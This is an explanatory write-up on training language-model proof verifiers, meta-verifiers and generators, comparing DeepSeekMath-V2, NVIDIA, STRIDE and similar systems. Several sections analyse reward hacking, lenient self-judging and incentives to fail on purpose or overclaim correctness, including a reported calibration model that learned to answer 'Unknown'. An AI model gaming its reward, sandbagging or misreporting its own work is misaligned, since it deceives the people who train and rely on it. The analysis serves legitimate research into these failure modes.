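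CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to catch more real problems and to contain more false ones. DeepSeek later faced the same trade-off. A test that counted only the bugs caught would have favoured whichever critic reported the most problems, even if many were false.

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected people to struggle to judge critiques unaided. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that the critique missed an important bug. Such omissions are much easier to notice when the bug is already known. DeepSeek's mathematicians graded critiques without a list of known faults, and were instructed to disregard what the critique had missed.

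### Comparing critiques with expert annotations

*AdvancedMathBench* also rewards a verifier for its explanation, but its meta-verifier only compares that explanation with expert notes. For each training proof, experts recorded the first fatal error, any smaller errors before it, and a comment on what is wrong. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, is instructed not to grade the proof itself.

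A fault counts as a match only if the critique points to the same step and gives substantially the same reason. The meta-verifier then awards one of four scores:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, all the relevant errors found, nothing significant invented | 1.0 |
| Right verdict and the main error found, but smaller errors missed or a few minor ones invented | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, but the main error missed or serious false objections made | 0.5 |
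| Wrong verdict | 0 |

A critique that correctly passes a sound proof also gets 1.0. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this one penalizes missed faults directly.

It is more forgiving of invented faults. A critique that correctly rejects a proof for an entirely imaginary reason still gets 0.5, while DeepSeek's reward would be 0. For the primes proof, the two systems reverse the order of the bad critiques. DeepSeek gives 0 to the invented objection and 0.5 to the critique that finds nothing. *AdvancedMathBench* gives 0.5 to the invented objection and 0 to the critique that finds nothing. (Its experts would mark the slip as a small error, and any marked error makes "incorrect" the right verdict.)

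DeepSeek's version suits a verifier whose critiques will guide repairs, because a false objection can lead the generator to rewrite a sound step. The *AdvancedMathBench* version is better for a verifier used mainly to reject bad proofs.

Comparing a critique with an expert's notes is also much easier. In a human check, gpt-oss-120b's assessments agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time, but when the same model judged proofs unaided, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. The method works only for proofs that experts have annotated, and the team had about 2,000 such annotations for training. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can assess a critique of any proof, which makes it useful for labelling new proofs.

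*AdvancedMathBench* tested a verifier trained without the reward for explanations. With the reward, the verifier rejected about five percentage points more of the invalid proofs and accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs (66.1%, compared with 65.5% without it). The balanced score, the harmonic mean of the two shares, rose from 66.4 to 69.0.

Changes to the training data made a bigger difference. Adding more expert annotations of difficult proofs made the verifier so strict that it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs, and the balanced score fell back to 66.4. The team then added about 1,200 correct proofs, made by repairing flawed ones with the experts' suggestions, which raised the balanced score to 79.1. Requiring eight passes to agree raised it to 82.1. The reward for explanations accounts for 2.6 points of the total gain of 20.6.

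This comparison counted only verdicts, so it unfortunately doesn't show whether the explanations improved. Better explanations were the purpose of the reward, and the experts' notes would have made their quality fairly easy to measure.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier is also a language model and can make mistakes. DeepSeek rewards it for matching an expert's grade, regardless of its reasons, so it can give a critique the right grade for the wrong reason. This is the same loophole it was built to close in the verifier. A third model could check the meta-verifier's analysis, but that model would need checking too.

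A meta-verifier could also reach the right grade by bad reasoning, but this does less harm than it does in a verifier, because only the meta-verifier's grade enters the reward and nobody uses its written analysis to repair a proof. It would still reward the right critiques, though it might fail on critiques unlike those it was trained on.

Shao and colleagues argue more generally that checking a fault someone has named is easier than finding one, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They report no measurements for either claim, but the first is plausible because a verifier has to check every line of a ten-page proof, whereas a meta-verifier can go straight to the line in question.

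Experiments with CriticGPT offer some evidence that people can improve a model's critiques even when they are worse than the model at finding bugs. Contractors who started from one of its critiques in effect acted as meta-verifiers, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. On the mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when they worked alone, 83% when they compared two earlier answers, and 91% when they also read two critiques of those answers. The time per question hardly changed.

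Part of this gain comes from seeing more of other people's work. A majority vote among three critiques takes roughly the same total effort as one critique of critiques, and was right 87% of the time. The remaining advantage is two or three questions out of 64.

Language models gained much less. On difficult mathematics questions, a critique of critiques was right 26.9% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 26.1% for a plain critique, and the figures for Qwen2.5 14B were 35.2% and 34.6%. When both critiques they were given were wrong, Gemma recovered the right answer 4.8% of the time and Qwen 1.6%. These are small models from 2024 with no special training in criticism, so a trained meta-verifier should do better. But the models mostly agreed with the critiques they were given, and a meta-verifier that did the same would miss the verifier's errors.

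More recent evidence suggests that judging a proof again may help more than checking the critique. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used one model to judge each step of many written solutions and trained a smaller verifier on those judgements. In one version, the judging model then criticised its own judgements, looking for errors it had missed or wrongly reported, and revised them. In another, it judged each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step was used.

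On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the verifier trained on single judgements scored 63.9. Self-criticism raised the score to 65.8, while the majority vote raised it to 67.5. When the verifier also had to write out its reasons, the scores were 59.8, 62.1 and 65.7. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because it used 16 judgements per solution, while self-criticism used only three model calls. But self-criticism also added little when combined with a majority vote on the overall verdict, raising one verifier's score from 66.6 to 66.9 and lowering the other's from 65.0 to 63.7.

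Checking a critique is also not always easier than checking the proof itself. Suppose a critique says that an inequality in step 4 fails for some n. If the critique is right, a single counterexample confirms it, but if it is wrong, the meta-verifier has to establish that the inequality holds for every n, which was the verifier's original job. This harder case matters because DeepSeek built the meta-verifier to reject invented faults.

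A verifier can also find a real fault that is too subtle for the meta-verifier to recognise. The meta-verifier then marks the fault as invented, and the verifier receives no reward for a correct critique. If the proof deserved 0.5, the verifier would have received a higher reward by reporting no fault. This training can therefore limit a verifier to the level of its meta-verifier, and adding human grades helps only where the mathematicians can tell which model is right.

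The most serious limit is that a meta-verifier has nothing to check when the critique misses the fault. Moshkov and colleagues describe a proof that their system accepted even though it relied on an invalid argument about swapping columns and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three versions of NVIDIA's model had each read the proof eight times, giving it full marks all 24 times. If those critiques named no faults, a meta-verifier following DeepSeek's rules would have had to approve their analysis, and so would any further models checking the same critiques.

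## Training the generator and the verifier in turns

Once DeepSeek had a verifier whose critiques mostly held up, it could use the verifier's scores to train the proof generator. The basic objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}_p,\; Y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid X)}\,[R_Y]$$

where X is a problem from the team's set of 17,503, Y is a proof that the generator π_θ writes for it, and R_Y is the verifier's score for that proof (0, 0.5 or 1). Training adjusts θ, the generator's weights, to raise the average score. (The full reward also has a smaller term for accurate self-assessment.)

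The formula contains no expert grade and no reference solution, so nothing rewards the generator for rigour that the verifier can't detect.

### One round of DeepSeek's schedule

Shao and colleagues train the two models in alternating stages:

| Stage | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Train the verifier | The verifier | The labelled proofs and critiques it learns from |
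| Train the generator | The generator | The verifier that scores its proofs |
| Merge the two skills | A single model that can both write and verify | The selected outputs that it learns to imitate |

The generator starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier. The merging stage uses rejection fine-tuning (sampling many outputs, discarding those that fail a check, and training a model to imitate the rest). The next round's verifier starts from the merged model.

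A generator that starts from the verifier's weights can already recognize gaps in proofs. The merge passes skills from the generator back to the verifier. The verifier doesn't change while the generator learns new ways of proving things, so if its next round of training started from its old weights, it would have to judge arguments it couldn't have written. Shao and colleagues don't test either choice separately, so these reasons for the design are plausible but untested.

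The generator and the verifier start as copies of the same model, but only the generator changes during its training stage. If one set of weights did both jobs, an update meant to improve the proofs could also make the scoring more lenient, and the average reward could rise without the proofs getting better. Freezing the verifier keeps the scoring standard the same throughout the stage.

### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

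A verifier can become less reliable without changing at all, because the proofs it reads change. Suppose it passes 90% of sound proofs, 5% of proofs with an obvious flaw and 60% of proofs with a subtle one. Here are 100 proofs from early in the generator's training and 100 from later (the numbers are invented):

| | Sound | Obviously flawed | Subtly flawed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
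| Early: written | 20 | 70 | 10 | |
| Early: passed | 18 | 3.5 | 6 | 12% |
| Later: written | 50 | 10 | 40 | |
| Later: passed | 45 | 0.5 | 24 | 49% |

Early on, filtering by the verifier raises the share of sound proofs from 20% to 65%. Later, when the verifier's rate of false accepts has quadrupled, filtering raises the share only from 50% to 65%, so the generator can learn much less from the verifier.

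Training alone produces this shift. A subtly flawed proof receives a reward of 0.6 on average and an obviously flawed one 0.05, so the generator can raise its reward by replacing obvious errors with either subtle errors or sound arguments. DeepSeek therefore retrains the verifier on newly labelled proofs between rounds.

### Four recipes that leave the judge alone

Several projects in 2026 trained good proof generators without retraining the judge. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. Their model, SU-01, has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. It first learned to imitate 338,000 worked examples, including examples of checking and repairing proofs. Reinforcement learning then began with 8,967 problems whose answers a program or another model could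 check. In the next stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 read whole solutions and scored each one 0 or 1. It also scored solutions to the problems with checkable answers, except the physics problems.

SU-01's training reuses failed proofs. If the attempts at a problem score below 0.5 on average, the system turns the failed ones into repair tasks, each containing the problem, the failed proof, and an instruction to criticise the argument and write a corrected version. These tasks make up about 20% of later batches. The prompt doesn't include the judge's critique, so the generator has to find the fault itself. Failed repairs don't become new repair tasks, which keeps the model from training repeatedly on problems it can't yet solve.

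SU-01 also reuses rare successes. When exactly one of eight attempts passes, the system stores that proof and later adds it to a new group of attempts at the same problem. Training uses a relative of GRPO in which an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If seven new attempts all fail, they provide no signal on their own, but adding the stored proof to the group gives that proof an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. The system retires a problem once at least four new attempts pass.

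Li and colleagues argue that such a proof is safer to replay than a solution that merely reached the right answer, since the judge has read the whole argument. That is a fair comparison, but the rule for storing proofs also tends to pick out the judge's mistakes. Take a problem that the generator cannot solve at all, and suppose the judge passes each flawed attempt with a probability of 5%. The chance that exactly one of eight attempts passes is 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or about 28%. More than a quarter of such problems would then contribute a wrong proof for the model to learn from repeatedly. (This treats the judge's errors as independent, and the 5% is only an illustration.)

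*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker judge but gave it more guidance. The judge is GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and the generator has 4 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the score for certain incomplete proofs.

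The marking scheme supplies much of the mathematics that the judge would otherwise have to work out. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B with moderate reasoning graded nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter version with extensive reasoning. They chose the smaller model for its speed, because a slow judge delays the rest of the training system. The Qwen3 models they tried couldn't reliably apply every item in a scheme.

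Partial marks also provide a signal when no attempt is complete. If four proofs score 0, 1, 1 and 5 out of 7, pass-or-fail grading gives them all the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal. With partial marks, the best proof gets an advantage of about +1.7. However, every new problem needs its own marking scheme, and a scheme built around one route may undervalue a sound proof that takes another.

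Before this stage, QED-Nano was trained to imitate about 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Some were wrong, but Qu and colleagues kept them because the model might still learn something from them about how to write a proof. This training gave the model a better start but also made it long-winded. The examples were at most 45,000 tokens long, yet the model sometimes produced hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was failing. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of its attempts ran past the length limit, which made it hard to reward the mathematics in them.

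Qu and colleagues therefore trained the generator to work in shorter stretches. The generator writes part of its reasoning, a fixed second model summarizes the progress, and the generator continues from the problem and the summary. Reinforcement learning can then improve long attempts without handling each one as a single very long output.

MiniMax used outside frontier models as judges because its own earlier models could not yet verify proofs well enough to supply a reliable reward. It therefore reversed DeepSeek's order, training the generator first and then its Verifier Expert, which never supplied the generator's reward.

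The generator's training also produced data for a third model, which repairs proofs. It receives a problem, a flawed proof and the judges' analysis of the flaw, and writes several corrected versions. MiniMax kept only the corrections that the judges rated as having no errors or only minor gaps, and trained the model to imitate them. All three experts then contributed to training the final M3 model. Unlike SU-01's repair tasks, these tasks teach a model to act on criticism it did not write, so the repairs depend on that criticism being right.

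NVIDIA kept its two kinds of training apart. Moshkov and colleagues made two specialists from the same general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One learned by imitation from 414,890 examples covering 15,818 problems:

| Type of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Repairing a proof | 67,971 | 16% |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Checking a critique or self-assessment | 52,016 | 13% |

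DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later general model from DeepSeek, wrote the initial proofs and revised the unsuccessful ones up to three times. Wrong proofs were so common that the team discarded some of the verification examples that scored a proof 0, but kept all the valid ones that gave 0.5 or 1. More than two-thirds of the examples teach the model being trained to judge, and it also learns any mistaken judgements that the filtering missed.

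The other specialist started from the general model, not the first specialist, and went straight to reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Problems solved every time or never would probably have provided no training signal. The specialist's reward largely follows DeepSeekMath-V2's but omits the part for self-assessment. Moshkov and colleagues describe no retraining of the judge during this stage. They ran both specialists alongside the general model in the competition rather than merging them.

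Three of these four recipes, though they look simpler than DeepSeek's, depend on models that DeepSeek had already trained. SU-01 learned from both DeepSeek's solutions and DeepSeek's judge, QED-Nano imitated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, and NVIDIA used DeepSeek models to write proofs and select problems. A fixed judge can improve a generator a lot when the generator starts out much weaker than the judge, as in SU-01, which had only 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A laboratory can't rely on this if its generator is already as good as any available judge.

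### What DeepSeek reused in its later models

DeepSeek reused the DeepSeekMath-V2 data and reward in at least one general model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the experimental Speciale variant used both to improve its mathematical proofs. Speciale trained only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers. For the standard V3.2 model, the paper describes rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, with no learned proof verifier. Speciale later supplied the worked examples for SU-01 and the judgements that NVIDIA used to select its problems, so DeepSeekMath-V2 also influenced those systems through Speciale.

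The link to the next generation of models is less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites DeepSeekMath-V2 for a method used at test time, in which the model writes proofs in ordinary language, discards those that fail its own checks, and passes the rest to an agent that writes Lean. Its description of how DeepSeek trained the specialist models behind V4 does not mention the DeepSeekMath-V2 dataset or reward.

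V4 goes further in combining the two roles. For tasks that a simple program can't check, the model being trained also judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and judgements together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust with only a small set of human annotations. But the judge now changes along with the answers it scores, which DeepSeekMath-V2 avoided by training in separate stages, and DeepSeek doesn't directly compare this with using a frozen judge to show whether it matters.

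DeepSeek also changed how it merges skills, by training V4 through distillation from more than ten specialist models. V4 writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for every possible next token toward those of the specialists. Rejection fine-tuning transfers only the text of the selected outputs, whereas distillation also transfers the probabilities the specialists assigned to the alternatives.

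### Updating both models every few steps

Making the stages very short is an obvious way to keep the verifier from going stale. *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, updates the verifier once for every three updates to the generator. The verifier first gets 40 updates alone to learn the format and reach reasonable accuracy before its scores affect the generator.

Each problem has a known final answer, but nobody labels the individual steps of the solutions. The verifier reads a solution, marks each step correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches whether the final answer is right, plus up to 0.8 for correct formatting.

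The generator earns a reward for the right answer and another for each step. If a solution has K steps, a step that the verifier marks correct earns 1/K and one that it marks incorrect earns −1/K. The advantages from the two rewards are then combined:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{steps}}$$

With GRPO, α decays from 0.1 to 0.001, so the verifier has most of its influence early on, and the answer key determines nearly all of the training signal by the end. The team chose this decay partly to limit reward hacking.

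Co-training nearly failed at the start because most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to label everything incorrect. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, those labels are correct 90% of the time. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size fixed the problem. In this example, each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the ratio of total weight between wrong and right solutions falls from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1.

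The team also froze each model in turn on a toy task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and performed worse in the end than one trained on answers alone. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the outset, so the experiment shows that a bad verifier does harm, but not that a good one goes out of date and needs retraining.

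Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that another weakness of this kind of co-training is that step rewards are hard to align with the true outcome, so they can push the generator in the wrong direction and make its updates unreliable. A correct solution can lose reward when the verifier misjudges its steps, and a wrong solution can gain reward for steps the verifier should have rejected.

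STRIDE keeps the co-trained verifier but stops using its marks as a reward. Each cycle has nine parts ordinary generator training, three parts verifier training and one part guided repair. When a solution fails and the verifier correctly classifies it as wrong, the system finds the first step that the verifier flagged. If that is step 4, the generator restarts from four points, one before each of steps 1 to 4. For the restart at step 4, the prompt includes the verifier's explanation of the error. The earlier restarts cover cases where the solution took a poor approach before the flagged step.

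The reward for these new attempts depends only on whether their answers match the answer key. If the verifier's advice is wrong and every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, so the advice does no damage. This protection is incomplete because some attempts could still reach the right answer by bad reasoning and be rewarded.

When Zhang and colleagues added step rewards back to STRIDE, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 84.6% to 82.6%. That is a difference of ten problems, so it is only modest evidence that step rewards do harm. In the same comparison, RL Tango, which uses noisy step rewards throughout, scored 81.4%, much better than the 74.6% from training on answers alone without a verifier.

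STRIDE also provides a better test of freezing the verifier. Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the verifier at different points and found that the earlier they stopped, the worse the generator did. With a verifier that was never trained, accuracy was 75.2%, barely above the result with answers alone. But a verifier frozen later is both more skilled and more familiar with the generator's current mistakes, so the test can't separate those two benefits.

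Rewarding a verifier only for its overall verdict can evidently teach it a good deal about where errors are, which complicates the case for rewarding it directly for finding real faults. STRIDE trained its verifier this way, and the verifier's accuracy at locating errors, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% to 68%. But the trained verifier still pointed to the wrong place about a third of the time, on problems much easier than olympiad proofs.

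### Why proofs don't come with these labels

RL Tango and STRIDE can retrain their verifiers every few updates because a program can label each new solution immediately by checking its final answer. Proofs have no final answer to check, so somebody has to read the argument, and mathematicians can't grade a new batch every few updates.

Using only problems with numerical answers wouldn't solve this. The earlier solution that inferred the answer 6 from a few values of n³ − n would get the label "correct". A verifier that rejected it for lack of proof would lose reward, so co-training on these labels would penalise the rigour that a proof verifier needs. If a learned verifier replaced the answer key, STRIDE would lose its safeguard against bad advice, because advice that led to a convincing but wrong proof could earn a positive reward.

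DeepSeek's longer stages leave the verifier out of date for longer, but they give the team time between rounds to label the new proofs.

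## Rewarding the generator for judging its own proofs accurately

DeepSeek's generator could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed out the faults, but it was bad at finding them itself. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They don't say how often this happened. This was a problem because hard proofs usually need several drafts, and the generator has nothing to revise if it judges its first draft correct.

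They therefore made accurate self-assessment part of the generator's reward. After each proof Y, the generator writes a self-assessment Z, which contains a critique and a score in the verifier's format and under the verifier's rubric. The verifier scores both the proof and the critique in the self-assessment. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\cdot(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

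R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, and s′ is the score the generator gave its own proof. As before, R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark for the critique (0, 0.5 or 1). The format reward is 0 if the proof or the self-assessment breaks the required format.

The generator's rating of its own proof affects only R_Z, so a high rating can't raise the proof's score. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a case without this separation, in which a model's own verdict served as its reward. The model came to approve almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

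### What each response earns

The table assumes that the format is right and that the critique gets full marks from the meta-verifier wherever this affects the reward.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (partly right) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
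| 0.5 (partly right) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (worthless) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a given proof, an accurate self-assessment always earns more than a false claim of correctness. Proof quality still matters more, since a partly right proof falsely claimed to be correct earns 0.50, while a worthless proof fully admitted to be so earns 0.24. If the generator finds a minor flaw in its draft, admitting the flaw adds 0.12 to its reward and fixing it adds 0.50. Shao and colleagues wanted this incentive because it favours a generator that finds and fixes as many problems as it can before submitting.

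Only R_score penalizes a false claim that a proof is correct, because the meta-verifier accepts any critique that lists no faults. The penalty for overclaiming therefore depends on the verifier detecting the flaw.

On hard problems, the self-assessment can influence training far more than its weight of 0.24 suggests. Suppose a group contains four worthless proofs and the generator rates only one of them as worthless. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. After GRPO's rescaling, the response with the accurate rating gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct proof in a group of four would get if R_Y were the whole reward. Without the self-assessment term, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

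If one of the four proofs is correct and the generator says so, the rewards are 1.00, 0.24, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.68, −0.17, −0.76 and −0.76. Training now slightly discourages the honest admission of error, and discourages the false claims of correctness much more.

In standard GRPO, one advantage applies to the whole response. In the group with no correct proof, training therefore reinforces the worthless proof along with the honest critique that follows it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a design that separates the answer from the self-assessment by having the model write a "confession" as a second output. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned. DeepSeek's generator also keeps the reward for its proof when it admits a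 flaw, but DeepSeek adds the proof and self-assessment rewards into a single number.

### Can it pay to fail on purpose?

A model that is rewarded for admitting failure might earn a higher reward by failing deliberately. The calculation below follows from DeepSeek's formula, though Shao and colleagues don't report it.

Suppose a genuine attempt at a problem has a probability p of being correct and is otherwise worthless, and the generator gives itself a 0. If the proof turns out to be correct, it earns 0.76. If the proof is worthless and the generator names the flaw, it earns 0.24. The average is

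$$0.76\,p + 0.24\,(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.52\,p$$

A deliberately bad proof with an honest admission earns 0.24, so a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. When p is above one half, the generator does even better by giving itself a 1, because of the median property of the score reward. The advantage of a genuine attempt depends on the proof having the larger weight. If the weights were swapped, a genuine attempt would be better than a deliberate failure only when its chance of success was above 76%.

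But the generator can name a flaw it planted much more easily than one it overlooked. Suppose it can never identify the flaw when a genuine attempt fails, so R_meta is 0. Its best option is then to give itself a 1, which earns 1.00 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, an average of p. A deliberate flaw still earns 0.24, which is more than that average when p is below 0.24. If p is 10%, for example, failing on purpose earns more than twice as much as a genuine attempt does on average.

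DeepSeek's meta-verification rules reduce this problem a little. A critique that scores a proof 0 without naming any fault still gets 0.5 from the meta-verifier. When the generator can't locate a likely flaw, it can therefore score its proof 0 anyway, for an average reward of 0.12 + 0.64p. This exceeds 0.24 when p is above about 0.19. Partial credit also helps, because an attempt with a 50% chance of being partly right and no chance of being fully correct earns 0.25 on average, even if the generator always rates it correct.

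Training can favour crude proof attempts over ambitious ones even if the generator isn't trying to fail. Some crude attempts at a hard problem have flaws that are easy to describe, such as checking ten cases and assuming the rest. A more ambitious attempt may contain a mistake that the generator can't detect. When both score 0, the crude attempt is more likely to come with an accurate critique, which is rewarded. Shao and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

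In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the same danger in models that state their confidence in a short answer. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. They proved that the best policy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than the one most likely to be right.

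Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. They doubled the squared-error penalty, so that below 50% confidence the best policy was to give a surely wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Their main test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and questions about supplied passages, some of which they had removed. Here is the model's accuracy after training:

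| Questions | Reward for correctness only | With squared-error penalty | With doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another, so a bad incentive doesn't always lead to this behaviour within a given run.

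DeepSeek's weights are on the safe side of this line as long as the generator can identify the flaws in its proofs. Its reward is also harder to exploit, because the generator must write a critique that the meta-verifier accepts and can't just answer "Unknown". The remaining risk is on problems that the generator almost never solves, where it also has the most trouble finding its errors.

### Warnings in the prompt

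DeepSeek also tells the generator to be honest. The prompt includes the rubric and tells the generator to give itself a 1 only if it can't find any problems. If it finds problems it can't fix, it may report them. The prompt describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution that the generator claims is correct, either falsely or without careful checking. It then warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

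The warning overstates what the reward does. The generator loses reward for a false claim only if the verifier catches the flaw, and even then it loses at most 0.24 and its reward never becomes negative. The instructions may still have helped, since the model could read what its graders look for before learning it from the reward. Shao and colleagues don't test the prompt and the reward separately, so any gain in honesty could come from either.

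### The test with 32 threads

The main evidence that the generator learned to judge its own work comes from 31 problems on the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent threads. In each thread, the generator wrote a proof and assessed it, then was given both and tried to fix the faults it had listed. The thread ended when the generator gave its proof full marks or reached the maximum number of attempts, which they varied from one to eight.

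They then ran their final verifier 32 times on each finished proof and took the majority score. The average score rose substantially as the limit increased. For each problem they also selected the proof with the highest self-assigned score, and these proofs scored much better than the average thread. The generator's self-assigned scores therefore helped predict the verifier's scores.

But the generator had trained on rewards from a closely related verifier, and R_score had specifically rewarded it for predicting that verifier's scores. If both models miss the same flaw, their agreement is counted as an accurate self-assessment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 of 32 proofs are sound, 6 have a flaw that neither model detects, and 18 have a flaw that both detect. Both models give full marks to 14 proofs and 0 to the rest. By the verifier's scores, picking a proof with full marks from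 the generator raises the success rate from 44% to 100%. The true rate rises from 25% to 57%, which is still a big improvement but much smaller than the measured one.

Shao and colleagues don't report any independent marking of the selected proofs for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of the gain was real. They also don't compare the generator with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so the test can't show that the reward caused the generator's ability to pick good proofs.

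Mathematicians marked the system's best proofs from three contests, which provides some evidence from outside the training loop. Shao and colleagues report that, on the problems the system did not fully solve, the generator typically identified the genuine issues in its proofs. This is encouraging because the generator would have an incentive to claim falsely that these proofs were correct. However, the system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, so this evidence covers only about four cases.

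### NVIDIA drops the term

NVIDIA's system won a gold medal at the 2026 Olympiad without a reward for accurate self-assessment. When Moshkov and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning specialist, they set the weights to 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-assessment. A correct proof earns 1, a partly right one 0.5 and a worthless one 0, whatever the generator claims about it. This removes both the incentive to fail on purpose and the penalty for a false claim about the proof.

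They give no reason for the change and don't compare the two versions. One plausible reason is that their search barely needed the generator's self-assessment. It accepted a proof only if two verifiers gave it full marks in all 16 separate readings. One variant of the search used the self-assessment as the last tie-breaker when ranking proofs, but the team abandoned that variant because it didn't improve the final result. In DeepSeek's 32-thread test, by contrast, the self-assessment determined when to stop revising and which proof to choose.

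NVIDIA still requests a self-assessment in its standard prompt for writing proofs, and repeats DeepSeek's warning about cheating there. The other specialist, trained by imitation, also learned from proofs that included self-assessments. The medal shows that a strong system can do without the reward when it has plenty of separate verification, but it doesn't show whether the reward would have improved NVIDIA's generator.

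### Does learning to judge improve the answers?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested the link between judging and solving more directly, using mathematics problems with known final answers. They trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models, rewarding one for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions had reached the right answer.

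The table gives each model's average accuracy on six sets of problems, and its accuracy at judging solutions by another model.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
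| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and used fewer tokens. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, against 4,458 for its counterpart. The models trained to judge also recovered more often when the experimenters inserted mistakes into a partly written solution and asked the model to continue. This supports DeepSeek's hope that a generator that learns to judge its work will also get better at correcting it.

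Chen and colleagues conclude that training to judge improves solving, but training to solve does not reliably improve judging. The second finding holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at judging by 4.4 points after training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained after training to judge. The models trained to solve were also not very hard to match. On MATH-500, with a majority vote over 32 answers per problem, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

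Other results suggest that models need to be trained to judge before their self-assessments are useful. Adding the smallest model's own verdicts to the majority vote raised its score on the same test from 55.2% to 56.4% for the version trained to judge, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained to solve. Each difference is six problems, so these results are weak evidence on their own.

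*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that, among models specialised in different tasks, those that were better at producing answers were also better at judging answers when they saw only the final result (a correlation of 0.63). But they tended to be worse at judging when they read the full reasoning (−0.53), as a proof verifier has to do.

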